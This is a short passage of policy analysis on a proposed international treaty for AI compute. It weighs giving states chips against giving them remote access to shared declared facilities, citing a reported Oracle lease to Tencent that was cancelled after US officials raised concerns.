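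Giving states chips would leave inspectors with many more sites to watch. Giving them remote access to existing declared facilities would avoid this, but the host could cut it off. In early November 2026, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after US officials expressed concerns, according to ChinaTalk. A state that gave up its own clusters for remote access would need stronger protection than a commercial contract. The treaty could place the shared capacity in several countries and let only the treaty body suspend a user, though each host would still control the power supply to its facilities.
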